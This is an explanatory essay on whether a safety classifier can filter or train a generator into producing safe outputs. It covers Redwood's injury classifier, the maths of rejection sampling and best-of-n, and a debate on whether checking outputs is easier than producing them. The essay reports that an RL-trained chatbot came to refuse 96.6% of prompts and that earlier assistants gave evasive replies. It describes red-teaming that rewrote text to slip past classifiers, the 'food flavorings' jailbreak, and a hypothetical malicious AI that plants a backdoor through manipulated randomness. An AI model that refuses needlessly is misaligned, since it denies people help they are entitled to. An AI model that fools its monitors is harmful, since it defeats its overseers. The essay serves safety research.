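# Whether a safety classifier is enough to train a generator of safe outputs

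## What the classifier, the generator and "enough" mean here

A generator is a system, such as a chatbot, that produces text, code, images or other outputs, usually in reply to an input. A safety classifier takes an input and the output produced for it, and returns a verdict, often a score between 0 and 1, on whether the output is unsafe or incorrect. Developers increasingly run the two together, because a generator trained on much of the internet can reproduce its dangerous content.

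A classifier that can tell bad outputs from good ones might be enough to make a generator safe, because a developer could use it to discard the bad outputs or to train the generator until it stops producing them. One reason for doubt is that language models already have a fair amount of this ability to recognise danger, and it doesn't reliably control what they write. *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but…* (2025) reports that even plain models recognise unsafe prompts and may still give unsafe responses.

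*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) presents a story-writing system that must never describe an injury. The team built it at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Given three sentences from a piece of fan fiction, a language model trained on such stories writes the next sentence. The choice of injuries was arbitrary, but ordinary people can recognise them fairly easily, and in the experiment they stood in for the catastrophes that a more powerful system might cause.

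An output counts as unsafe if, on the most natural reading, it introduces a new injury to a living person or animal, or reveals that an injury in the prompt is worse than the reader would have expected. The harm must be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death count. Paid labellers applied this rule to well over a hundred thousand pairs of prompt and sentence, and the classifier learned to predict their answers. The team treated "Unsure" answers as yes when training the classifier.

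The classifier has to see the prompt as well as the new sentence. In one test case, the new sentence is a character's sigh of "Not like Alex", which is harmless alone. But it follows a remark about not dying forgotten, so it means that Alex is dead, and three of the four classifiers the team tested let it through. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the same problem with its chatbot Claude. Attackers got Claude to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", and an answer about using food flavorings looks fine to a classifier that sees only the answer. Anthropic then moved to a classifier that reads each response in its full conversational context, a design explained in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

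### Blocking, choosing and rewarding

A developer can use a classifier in three ways. The simplest is as a filter, placed after the generator to let each output through or block it. After a block, the system can show a stock refusal, pass the request to a weaker model, or have the generator try again. Repeating this until an output passes is called rejection sampling, and the injury system works this way. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Ziegler said that once the classifier accepts a sample, "you can be pretty sure that it's good".

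The system can also use the score to choose among outputs. In best-of-n, it generates n outputs, say sixteen sentences, and keeps the one the classifier rates safest. Unlike a filter, this always returns an output, even when all sixteen are unsafe.

The third use changes the generator itself. Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator's internal numbers so that outputs with a high score become more likely. A learned scorer used this way is called a reward model, and many reward models rate helpfulness or style rather than safety. A milder version of this use is to clean the training examples with the classifier. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI doing both for GPT-5. A judge model first removes examples with unsafe answers, the generator learns from the rest, and reinforcement learning with a reward model follows.

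### Two kinds of error, and what the rates leave out

A false accept is an unsafe output that the classifier passes. A false reject is a safe output that it blocks. If the classifier returns a score, its threshold is the chosen score at which it starts blocking outputs. Ziegler and colleagues set theirs very low, and the first version of their classifier passed a sentence only if its injury score was below 0.174%. On about 100,000 randomly drawn examples, it passed 2 of the 2,447 injurious sentences and blocked 25.5% of the harmless ones. A higher threshold would have blocked fewer harmless sentences but passed more injurious ones, so reducing both errors at once requires a better classifier.

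How much a false reject matters depends on the use. The story writer only has to draw again. A chatbot may turn away someone with an honest question, which is why Anthropic treats the 0.38% rise in refusals of harmless queries from its first generation of these filters as a real drawback. The next generation's rate was 0.05%. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic warned that a new classifier for its Claude Fable 5 model flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. It then announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) an update that cut "fallbacks", where a biology question sends the user to a less capable model, by about 85%.

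Every such rate depends on which examples were used and who decided which of them were really unsafe. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that a classifier for conversations about building nuclear weapons caught 94.8% of them in tests, with no false alarms. Its makers had also trained it on synthetic prompts. A newer system has Claude assess its own conversations for later review. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, it finds 78% of the potentially harmful conversations on Fable 5. That figure is measured against a second, more expensive classifier, so it doesn't account for harm that both miss.

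All these figures are also averages. Let p(x) be the chance that the system gives an unsafe output for input x, and D(x) the share of all inputs that are x. The average error rate is the sum of D(x)·p(x) over all inputs, and the worst case is the largest p(x) for any input. Ziegler and colleagues imagine a model that misbehaves whenever SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, turns its input into a string that starts with 80 zero bits. This happens for about one in 10²⁴ random inputs, so the average error rate is practically zero and random testing would almost certainly miss the fault, even though the worst case is certain failure.

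The classifier can also miss injuries described in ordinary language. In one sentence that the project's contractors wrote to get past it, the narrator is beating a gang member with his fists and says "Say hello to my brother Advik in Inferno", which implies that the brother is dead. According to *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood originally aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. That aim concerns the system's worst-case behavior.

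### Why a merely safe generator is easy to make

If safety were all that mattered, nobody would need a classifier, because a story generator could continue every prompt with "The sun rose" and harm no one. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper on training a chatbot with feedback from AI, makes the same point about an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know", which would be harmless but "completely useless". This was a practical problem in Anthropic's earlier work, where human raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. Researchers now measure needless refusal as a failure in its own right. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) cites two benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, that consist of harmless prompts containing alarming words.

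Usefulness isn't quite enough either. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe two generators that make no errors. One always answers "I don't know". The other repeats random pieces of its training text, which they assume to be free of errors. Each of the second generator's outputs might be a good document, but the generator doesn't match the whole spread of possible text, which is the purpose of a language model. So a developer wants a generator whose outputs are safe, useful and varied.

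A safety classifier doesn't measure the last two, so they have to come from somewhere else. With a filter, they come from the base generator, meaning the generator before any filtering or further training. Ziegler and colleagues checked for loss by asking people to compare filtered with unfiltered sentences. They chose the strictest threshold at which they could be confident that the filtered sentence would win at least 48% of the time, where 50% means no loss. In training, usefulness usually needs its own score. Yuan and colleagues give each response a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and set the reward to r = h·s. A full set of dangerous instructions with h = 1 and s = 0 gets no reward, a curt refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and a safe general overview with h = 0.7 and s = 1 gets 0.7. Multiplying the scores gives safe but useless responses almost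 as little reward as helpful but harmful ones. This method requires a helpfulness score, which the safety classifier doesn't supply.

### How far the outputs move

Filtering and training both change how often each output appears. The usual measure of this change is the KL divergence. For a new distribution P and an old one Q, it is the sum over all outputs y of P(y)·ln(P(y)/Q(y)), measured in nats. This is the average, over the new system's outputs, of how much more likely each output has become on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the distribution has not changed.

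Suppose a filter uses rejection sampling and, for some prompt, its classifier has an acceptance rate of a, meaning it passes that fraction of the base generator's outputs. The blocked outputs disappear and every other output becomes 1/a times as likely, so the KL divergence from the base generator is ln(1/a). Passing half of the outputs gives 0.69 nats, and passing one in a thousand gives 6.9. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 0.5 in their training runs because an early check had found no significant loss of quality there. For a single prompt, that corresponds to passing about 61% of outputs. A filter that passes half of the outputs can at most double the frequency of any one of them, including a mistake, whereas training against a score has no such built-in limit.

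Distribution shift means that a classifier or generator handles inputs or outputs of a different kind from those it was trained on. The injury classifier was trained mostly on fan fiction, so hospital records would be a shift. So would the outputs of a generator trained for a long time to score well on the classifier.

### Four senses of "enough"

People who disagree about whether a classifier is enough are sometimes answering different questions. On the most generous reading, "enough" means that a good classifier could in principle be turned into a source of safe and useful outputs, given unlimited time and computing power.

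A stronger claim is that a classifier is enough without excessive computation. Rejection sampling needs 1/a draws on average, where a is the fraction of outputs the classifier accepts. The injury system rejects 50–60% of its generator's sentences, so it needs 2 to 2.5 draws for each sentence it keeps, which is practical. If only one output in a billion were acceptable, the method would need a billion draws on average and be useless. Running the classifier also adds to the compute needed to run the model, by 23.7% for Anthropic's first generation of classifiers and about 1% for the next.

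"Enough" can also mean enough under deliberate attack, where someone searches for inputs on which the classifier fails. The worst case then matters far more than the average. The attacker need not be a user. Ziegler and colleagues had in mind future AI systems that try to get around their filters.

Last, "enough" may mean that training with the classifier produces a generator that is safe without it, so the developer can drop the classifier at deployment. This matters most when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because whoever runs the model can leave the classifier out.

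### The argument in five premises

The case for "yes" has more steps than the quick version suggests.

1. Whether an output is unsafe can be judged from the output and its context. This fails when the harm depends on something outside the text. Yuan and colleagues discuss a request for the electric current that will set off a pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away, where the same answer might help a fireworks crew or someone who means harm.
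2. The classifier judges correctly. This fails when it makes more false accepts, or more false rejects, than the use can tolerate.
3. The generator can reach safe, useful outputs at bearable cost. This fails when such outputs are too rare among the things it produces, or absent.
4. The classifier stays correct on the outputs that training leads to. This fails when training finds the classifier's mistakes and makes them common, a case of overoptimisation, in which the score rises while true safety falls. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, observe that training a generator to avoid a filter often pushes its outputs towards the classifier's boundary between safe and unsafe, where errors of both kinds increase.
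5. A generator trained on passed outputs goes on producing safe ones for new inputs. This fails when good behaviour on the training inputs leaves behaviour elsewhere open: a thousand harmless sentences about picnics tell nobody what the generator will write about a battle.

Therefore the classifier is enough.

A developer who uses the classifier only to filter or select the generator's outputs, without training the generator, doesn't need premises 4 and 5.

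## Filtering and selecting without changing the generator

A developer can use the classifier to discard outputs or pick the best of several without changing the generator. How well either method works depends on how often the generator produces unsafe outputs and how often the classifier is wrong, and a few formulas relate these quantities.

### Rejection sampling

For a given prompt, let p be the share of the base generator's outputs that are unsafe, m the share of unsafe outputs that the classifier passes (the miss rate), and f the share of safe outputs that it blocks (the false-reject rate). Rejection sampling draws outputs until the classifier passes one.

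A single draw is unsafe and passes with probability pm. It is safe and passes with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). Adding the two gives the acceptance rate:

A = pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)

Each draw is independent of the ones before it, so a blocked output leaves the system where it started. The output that finally gets through is therefore unsafe with probability

r = pm / A

As before, the system needs 1/A draws on average, and the KL divergence from the base generator is ln(1/A).

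The formula for r is easier to understand as odds, the unsafe share divided by the safe share:

r / (1 − r) = [p / (1 − p)] × [m / (1 − f)]

A filter that misses a fraction m of unsafe outputs and blocks a fraction f of safe ones multiplies the odds of an unsafe output by m/(1 − f). A classifier that misses one unsafe output in 1,000 and blocks a quarter of the safe ones cuts the odds by a factor of 750. With the same miss rate, blocking no safe outputs would raise that factor only to 1,000. A strict threshold can therefore be worthwhile, because it blocks some safe outputs but can make the miss rate many times smaller.

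Redwood's injury filter provides realistic values for the formula. The generator introduced an injury in about 2.4% of sentences without the filter and about 0.003% with it. The filter passed roughly two thirds of randomly drawn sentences. Rearranging the formula gives a miss rate of m = rA/p = 0.00003 × 0.667 / 0.024, or about 1 in 1,200, which agrees with the team's count of 2 misses among 2,447 injurious sentences. An acceptance rate of two thirds also implies that the filter blocks about 32% of safe sentences. The measured figure was nearer 25%, but the difference hardly affects what follows.

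The table keeps those two error rates fixed and changes only the prompt.

| Unsafe share before filtering (p) | Average draws (1/A) | KL divergence (nats) | Unsafe share after filtering (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.003% |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.12% |
| 90% | 14 | 2.7 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 131 | 4.9 | 11% |
| 99.9% | 660 | 6.5 | 55% |

In the last row, more than half of the outputs that pass the classifier are unsafe, even though the same classifier looked almost perfect. Of 10,000 draws, only 10 are safe, and about 7 of those pass. The other 9,990 are unsafe, and the classifier misses one in 1,200, so about 8 of them pass. Ziegler gave the same explanation on AXRP, saying that for some prompts the system may need 20 or so draws before the classifier accepts one, and each draw is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake.

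The calculation assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same on every prompt, but they may be higher or lower for a battle scene than for an ambiguous conversation. A developer who has measured the miss rate only on ordinary prompts has no reason to expect a lower rate on hard ones, and an attacker can choose the prompt.

Lowering the limit on the number of draws helps a good deal. The injury system stops after 100 draws and returns an empty completion. On the 99.9% prompt, it returns nothing 86% of the time and something unsafe about 8% of the time. With a limit of 10 draws, the chance of an unsafe output falls to about 0.8%. The lower limit would have almost no effect on an ordinary prompt with an acceptance rate of two thirds, which would return nothing only once in 59,000 attempts. Early in the project, Redwood's researchers considered making the classifier stricter each time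 it rejected an output, since a long run of rejections is evidence that the prompt is dangerous.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n can return a particular bad output only if it appears among the n draws. If the base generator produces that output with probability e, it appears there with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which is never more than n times e. With n = 16, best-of-n returns an output that the base generator produces once in a million attempts at most 16 times in a million. This holds however bad the classifier is, even if it gives that output the best score. The same limit applies to a whole category of outputs, such as all those that fool the classifier.

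*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given output y when no two outputs share a score. If F is the chance that a random draw scores no better than y, and G is the chance that it scores strictly worse, this probability is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, because best-of-n returns y when all n draws score no better than y and at least one is y. For the top-scoring output, F is 1 and G is 1 − e, which gives 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ again. So the upper limit of n times e is nearly exact for a rare output with the best score.

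The KL divergence between the selected outputs and the base generator's outputs is also limited. Each possible output can be described by its score percentile u, from 0 to 1. The base generator's draws are spread evenly over the percentiles, while the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is highest near 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected outputs gives the limit, ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 3.6 for n = 100.

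Many papers treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it's only an upper bound. In one of their examples, a generator has two equally likely outputs, with scores 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the worse output with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

A classifier that returns only pass or fail gives no reason to prefer one passing output to another. If at least one of the n outputs passes and the system picks at random among those that do, it returns the same mixture of outputs as rejection sampling. With a graded score, the system instead picks the output the classifier rates safest, which can be one of the classifier's most confident mistakes.

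With the injury project's figures, 1 draw in 50,000 is both injurious and missed by the classifier. Pass/fail selection from 16 draws would return an injurious output about 0.003% of the time, the same rate as the filter. Selection on the graded score could return one up to 0.032% of the time, if the missed injuries got the best scores. The real figure would lie between the two, depending on how confident the classifier is when it's wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns more generally that drawing more outputs can make it easier to find ones that exploit the scorer's errors.

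Each extra draw also helps less than the one before. Beirami and colleagues show that the output selected from n draws outscores a fresh single draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is 80% for 4 draws, 94% for 16 and 99% for 100, while the computation required grows in proportion to n.

Like rejection sampling, best-of-n does badly when safe outputs are rare, because it returns an output even if every sample is unsafe. If 99.9% of outputs are unsafe, all 16 samples are unsafe 98% of the time. A developer who uses best-of-n should therefore also set a threshold that the winner must pass. An attacker who can make the same request many times and keep the worst reply multiplies the chance of a rare failure by up to the number of attempts.

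### The injury filter in practice

Redwood's project of 2021–22 is a good test of these formulas because the team never altered the generator during the experiment. The generator was GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the team had already fine-tuned on stories from fanfiction.net. They had accidentally taken the stories in alphabetical order, so most were about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Ziegler acknowledged on AXRP that this may have limited the test to a narrow range of injuries and, by weakening the generator, made its quality easier to preserve.

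The classifier was a much smaller model with 304 million parameters. Its training set had 166,210 examples, each a prompt with its completion. Injuries are rare in ordinary passages, so the researchers used rules of thumb to search for passages likely to contain them. With one rule, they looked for the word "sliced" near a weapon such as a sword, with no food such as bread in the passage. These searches raised the share of injurious examples in the training set to 10%. For the main test, they drew 100,033 new examples without these searches. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements.

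To choose a threshold, Ziegler and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of unfiltered completions for the same prompt and pick the better one. The team could then use these judgments to work out how any classifier at any threshold would affect quality, without collecting more. They also checked the chosen thresholds directly on 5,000 prompts, and contractors preferred the filtered sentence 49.2–49.6% of the time, depending on the classifier. For 3 to 13 of those prompts, the system found no acceptable sentence in 100 draws, and the team counted those as losses.

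Redwood first announced that its filter rejected over half of the proposed completions, but the paper's summary says a third. Both can be right, because the rate depends on whether one counts only the first draw for each prompt or every draw, including retries. If nine prompts in ten have an acceptance rate of 80% and the tenth has one of 8%, the filter rejects 27% of first draws. But the difficult prompt needs 12.5 draws on average and the others need 1.25, so the filter rejects 58% of all draws. The team reported a similar gap, with the classifiers rejecting about 30% of randomly drawn examples and 50–60% of the sentences proposed during rejection sampling.

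That gap also complicates the headline result. A user sees one output per prompt, so each prompt should count equally, but a simple tally of errors among accepted test examples underweights difficult prompts. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each test example by 1/A for its prompt, estimating A from 100 further draws. A missed injury could then count up to 100 times as much on a difficult prompt as on an easy one.

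The corrected estimate for the first classifier was 0.0030%. Applying the formula for r to the raw counts gives 0.0028%, so the correction made little difference in this sample. But the estimate is based on two missed injuries, and its 95% interval is zero to 0.007%. The paper warns that the sample probably lacked a few misses on difficult prompts, any of which would have raised the estimate substantially.

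Discarding a third of the possible continuations also does little harm in story-writing, because a story can continue in many equally good ways. Ziegler agreed with AXRP's host that Go would be different, because a player has to find a few good moves. He guessed that a developer couldn't set such a strict threshold for tasks like that without a serious loss. The choice of prompts also helped keep the loss small, since the quality test used ordinary passages and most fan fiction isn't fight scenes.

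### Trying to break the filter

The team was mainly interested in adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the developers add those to its training data. Contractors wrote 1,492 such examples by hand, and GPT-3, a larger language model, reworded these into 12,514 more. Contractors then produced another 4,904 with an editing tool that helped them rewrite injurious passages until the classifier's score fell. Every classifier had a training set of the same size, so any improvement would come from the kind of data rather than the amount.

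In the conference version, Ziegler and colleagues compare how long the contractors took to find a new failure with and without the tool.

| | First classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to find a failure, with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes to find a failure, without it | 20 | 44 |
| Injuries after filtering, ordinary prompts | 0.0030% | 0.0022% |
| Safe sentences blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |
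| Preference for the filtered sentence | 49.3% | 49.4% |

Adversarial training doubled the effort that an attacker needed. It made no measurable difference on ordinary prompts, but each classifier missed only two or three injuries there, too few to reveal an improvement. The team estimated that finding one failure by labelling random sentences would have cost about $10,000. A contractor with the tool could find one for about $8.

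The researchers became less positive about the project over the following months. Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" on AXRP in August 2022, since the team had hoped for many more nines of reliability. The next month, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* said that the team had fallen well short of its target and that its first announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, one researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence that states that a man dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to pass.

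The retrospective also shows that the classifier hadn't really learned from the adversarial examples. With the threshold at 50%, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of the tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, though people had labelled most such rewrites as injurious. The team thought the model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples. Contractors had also reused a few tactics that worked, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting the last set, so the doubled attack time may partly reflect the classifier learning to recognise the style of those attacks. The team thought the outcome was weak evidence of what a better-run attempt could achieve, because their training choices might explain it.

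In the project, a small classifier cut the rate of injuries on ordinary prompts about 800-fold, with almost no loss of quality and no change to the generator. But the same classifier failed within minutes when someone tried to beat it. The formulas above give no reason to expect a filter's good average performance to improve its worst case.

### Whether to train the generator as well

Redwood originally planned a second step. Once the classifier was good enough, the team would use it as a reward model to train a generator that wrote safe sentences on its own, since drawing repeated samples seemed too slow for a real product. This step would also have been easy to evaluate, because checking a sentence with a classifier is far cheaper than paying a person to read it.

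The team started looking into this step but dropped it. Training a generator to such high reliability would have needed new reinforcement learning methods, and they decided that the main benefit was speed, which they thought they could get more easily. A developer could use ordinary reinforcement learning until 99.9% of the generator's outputs passed the filter, then keep the filter to catch the rest. Getting an output that passed would take an average of 1/0.999, or about 1.001, draws, so redrawing would add about 0.1% to the computation.

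Running the classifier still takes compute. To reduce this, the Redwood team proposed making the classifier an extra head on the generator, a small output layer that reads the internal calculations the generator has already done. Some models, such as Google's LaMDA, already worked this way. Redwood never built its version, and the researchers expected merging the two models to have some further drawback.

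Training a generator to copy a filter's outputs makes them faster to produce but no safer. Even if the generator reproduces the filtered outputs exactly, its unsafe share is r, the same as the filter's. Running the classifier again would remove nothing, because the classifier passes every remaining unsafe output. On the prompt where 99.9% of outputs were unsafe, the trained generator would still be unsafe 55% of the time.

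Work on best-of-n supports the view that training gains little except speed. Beirami and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which best-of-n did at least as well as reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence from the base generator. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this comparison is legitimate even though best-of-n doesn't change the model, because KL divergence depends only on the outputs.

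The 0.1% figure is less certain because it depends on how the failures are distributed among prompts. If every prompt has an acceptance rate of 99.9%, filtering requires about 0.1% extra draws. But suppose that 999 prompts in 1,000 always produce accepted outputs, and the remaining one has an acceptance rate of 1%. The average acceptance rate is still about 99.9%, but the remaining prompt needs 100 draws on average, which raises the extra draws to about 10% overall. A developer could limit the number of draws per prompt, but the system would then sometimes return nothing.

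Speed also matters more for long outputs. If each sentence passes with probability 0.7, a 20-sentence story passes with probability 0.7²⁰, or 0.0008, so the system would need to generate about 1,250 stories to get one that passes. Filtering one sentence at a time requires generating only about 29 sentences. But early choices can lead to a point where the story has no acceptable continuation. Redwood tested only single sentences. Ziegler expected longer stories to become "kind of boring" instead, since each peaceful sentence makes another one more likely.

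Training could still do something that filtering can't if the generator generalises. It might learn from easy prompts to avoid injuries altogether and carry that over to prompts where the base generator hardly ever wrote a safe sentence. The unsafe share p would then be lower on those prompts even before filtering. Whether that happens is an empirical question that the formulas for filtering can't settle. The researchers later added a note to their argument, saying that these questions were subtler than they had thought and that they no longer completely stood by their claims.

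Their retrospective gives a separate reason for training a generator, based on the experiment's purpose. A classifier can let an injury through by accident because it doesn't understand the passage, but a generator that doesn't understand injuries will seldom describe one vividly. If the forbidden outputs are vivid descriptions of injuries, a trained generator that fails must have some grasp of what it's describing, and so should be able to learn not to do it. They thought such failures would resemble their real concern, a capable AI system that causes harm deliberately, more closely than a small model's misreadings do.

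A developer can also train the generator and keep the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves a theorem about an agent that acts step by step in an environment and must stay out of a set of failure states. If a perfect filter blocks only what it has to, then training the agent with the filter running, and using the same filter afterwards, doesn't reduce long-run performance. Developers could reuse one filter for any number of tasks in the same environment. In the terms used above, the theorem applies to a classifier with m = 0 and an f that is zero or close to it, whereas Redwood's classifier blocked a quarter of all safe sentences. So the theorem supports keeping the filter in principle but doesn't measure how much an imperfect filter would reduce performance.

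### A near-direct comparison

A direct test would use a classifier to filter one copy's outputs from a generator, train another copy on the same classifier's verdicts, and compare the two on the same prompts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind the Qwen language models, comes close to this. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot, on the verdicts of their own safety classifier. They tested it on 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, with other models as judges so that the chatbot couldn't score well merely by exploiting the classifier it had trained on.

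In the first version, the reward was 1 if the classifier judged both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. With its reasoning mode off, the chatbot's share of safe answers rose from 64.7% to 100%, according to WildGuard, an independent safety classifier, but its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. A second version of the reward also used a helpfulness score and penalised refusals. The chatbot trained with this version refused 5.3% of the time. WildGuard judged 98.1% of its answers safe, while a larger language model judged 86.5% of them safe.

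The experiment compared the trained chatbots with the untrained one, but not with a filtered version of the untrained one. A filter that passes a fraction A of outputs can make any output at most 1/A times as likely. As a rough estimate, if 64.7% of the untrained chatbot's answers pass on every prompt, filtering could raise refusals from 12.9% to at most about 20%. Training on the same kind of verdict raised them to nearly 97%, because always refusing earns full reward and nothing in that reward favours the chatbot's original mixture of answers.

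Prompts differ, however, in how often they lead to unsafe answers. The Qwen researchers sampled eight answers to each training prompt and discarded the prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because the training had to compare the two kinds. On a prompt whose eight answers were all unsafe, a filter might go through many draws and still return a refusal, an unsafe answer it missed, or nothing. A filtered chatbot would therefore probably refuse more than 20% of the time, and its failures would be concentrated on the prompts where the untrained chatbot was already worst. A trained generator could do better than a filter on those prompts if its training on the other prompts carries over.

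## Whether checking an output is easier than producing it

The filtering formulas took the classifier's error rates as given. How low those rates can go depends on how hard it is to recognise a good output. The usual reason for optimism is that recognising a good output is easier than producing one. If that holds generally, a classifier could supervise a generator much more capable than itself.

Much of the argument about this comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Its researchers often want AI systems to write alignment research, a harder kind of output than a chatbot's reply, and someone would then have to tell the good proposals from the bad.

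### Leike's case

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that evaluation is easier than generation in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He starts with formal problems. Computer scientists count a yes-or-no problem as easy if it belongs to the class P, which means some algorithm solves it in polynomial time. The number of steps then grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

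To check whether a given setting of 100 true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true, you only need to substitute the values. Finding such a setting by trying every possibility could take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or about 10³⁰. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody had proved it by mid-2026. If they're right, some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but no method that finds them quickly.

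Leike's other examples are informal. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play well, and he argues that this must be true of any sport worth watching. Buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. Employers spend far less time judging people's work than those people spend doing it, and if the judgments carried no information, promotions and firings would be random. He admits that the market for nutritional supplements works badly because buyers would need a laboratory to find out what the products contain.

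Leike uses peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, to argue that evaluation works for research too. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet when the organisers sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees in 2021, the committees agreed on 77% of their decisions to accept or reject.

Some of that agreement is luck. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree on 0.25² + 0.75², or 62.5%, of papers. So 77% is about 39% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The committees disagreed on the other 23% of papers. If both accepted a quarter of submissions, each rejected about 46% of the papers that the other accepted (11.5% out of 25%).

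Leike also reports 94% agreement on accepting the highest-rated papers. That is impressive if it means that the other committee accepted 94% of one committee's top papers. It means very little if it is the share of all papers on which the committees agreed about whether to give a top rating, because two committees that each gave top ratings to a random 3% of papers would agree 0.03² + 0.97², or 94%, of the time.

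Reviewers detect real differences in paper quality with about 1% of the effort of writing a paper, which supports Leike's point. But a NeurIPS committee is a weak filter. If the second committee's decisions were all correct, the first would cut the odds of a bad paper by a factor of about 3.5, compared with about 800 for Redwood's injury classifier. The comparison is rough because the second committee makes mistakes too. Agreement can also overstate accuracy, since two committees with the same blind spots will make the same mistakes.

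### Where Leike thinks it fails

Producing an output can be easier than checking it when the producer knows or can do something that the checker can't. Writing one's own signature, for example, is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but someone who sees only the encrypted file can't easily tell that it shows a dog. Leike observes that cryptography depends on this asymmetry.

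Leike also makes an exception for outputs designed to fool the checker. He mentions Go programs that play better than any human but lose to simple exploits. For alignment research, he imagines a malicious AI that writes training code and secretly manipulates the code's source of random numbers. This is enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden way to trigger bad behaviour, in the trained model. A reviewer who doesn't know the technique would find nothing wrong.

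Leike is also unsure whether code is easier to check than to write when the reviewer can't run it. Testing is a large part of what makes code easy to evaluate, but a reviewer who suspects that a program will attack the computer can't safely test it. Leike thinks rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

Leike, by then at Anthropic, is more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), but he writes that current methods depend on people being able to read and understand what models produce. Once models do things that people can't follow, he expects progress to feel like improving a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". He calls this problem unsolved but thinks developers can put it off, because human researchers will understand the work of an AI that is only as good as they are, and this AI can then help with its successors.

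### Writing a program that halts

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that using NP to show that checking is easier than finding is close to circular. NP contains, by definition, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, it follows only that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy.

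He then gives an example in which producing is easier than checking. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends. But no algorithm can correctly decide whether every possible program halts.

The standard proof starts by assuming that a program H always correctly determines whether a program halts. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, and that runs forever if H answers "halts" and stops if H answers "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist.

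Many properties of programs besides halting are undecidable. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, discusses Henry Gordon Rice's theorem, published in 1953, that no general procedure can tell whether a given program has a particular property. The theorem covers every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or that none has. It doesn't apply to a language model with a limit on the length of its inputs, since one could in principle try every input, but there are far too many to try.

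Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied under Wentworth's post that the example compares making a convenient object with judging the most awkward one. Someone asked for a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make a twelve-inch pile, but judging a pile 6.0000001 inches tall takes very precise instruments and a definition of "tall". The judge can ask for a taller pile instead. Christiano said he would do the same with programs. If he asked for one that halts and couldn't tell whether it did, he would "send it back".

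Wentworth answered that an adversary searches for outputs that fool the checker. These look fine rather than borderline, so the checker has no reason to send them back. He also thought the everyday examples work only because the checker doesn't have to catch everything. He expected almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review a paper if missing one error meant a death sentence.

Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either. On fraud, he thought that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching it. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a single failure does. A company that catches a third of its dishonest contractors can fire them and deter others, but catching a third is not enough if one undetected failure would be a catastrophe.

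The two also disagreed about computer security. Christiano conceded that confirming that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide a flaw anywhere in the code, so a defender has to check all of it. But once someone points to a flaw, others can usually confirm it quickly. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that is really hard to confirm.

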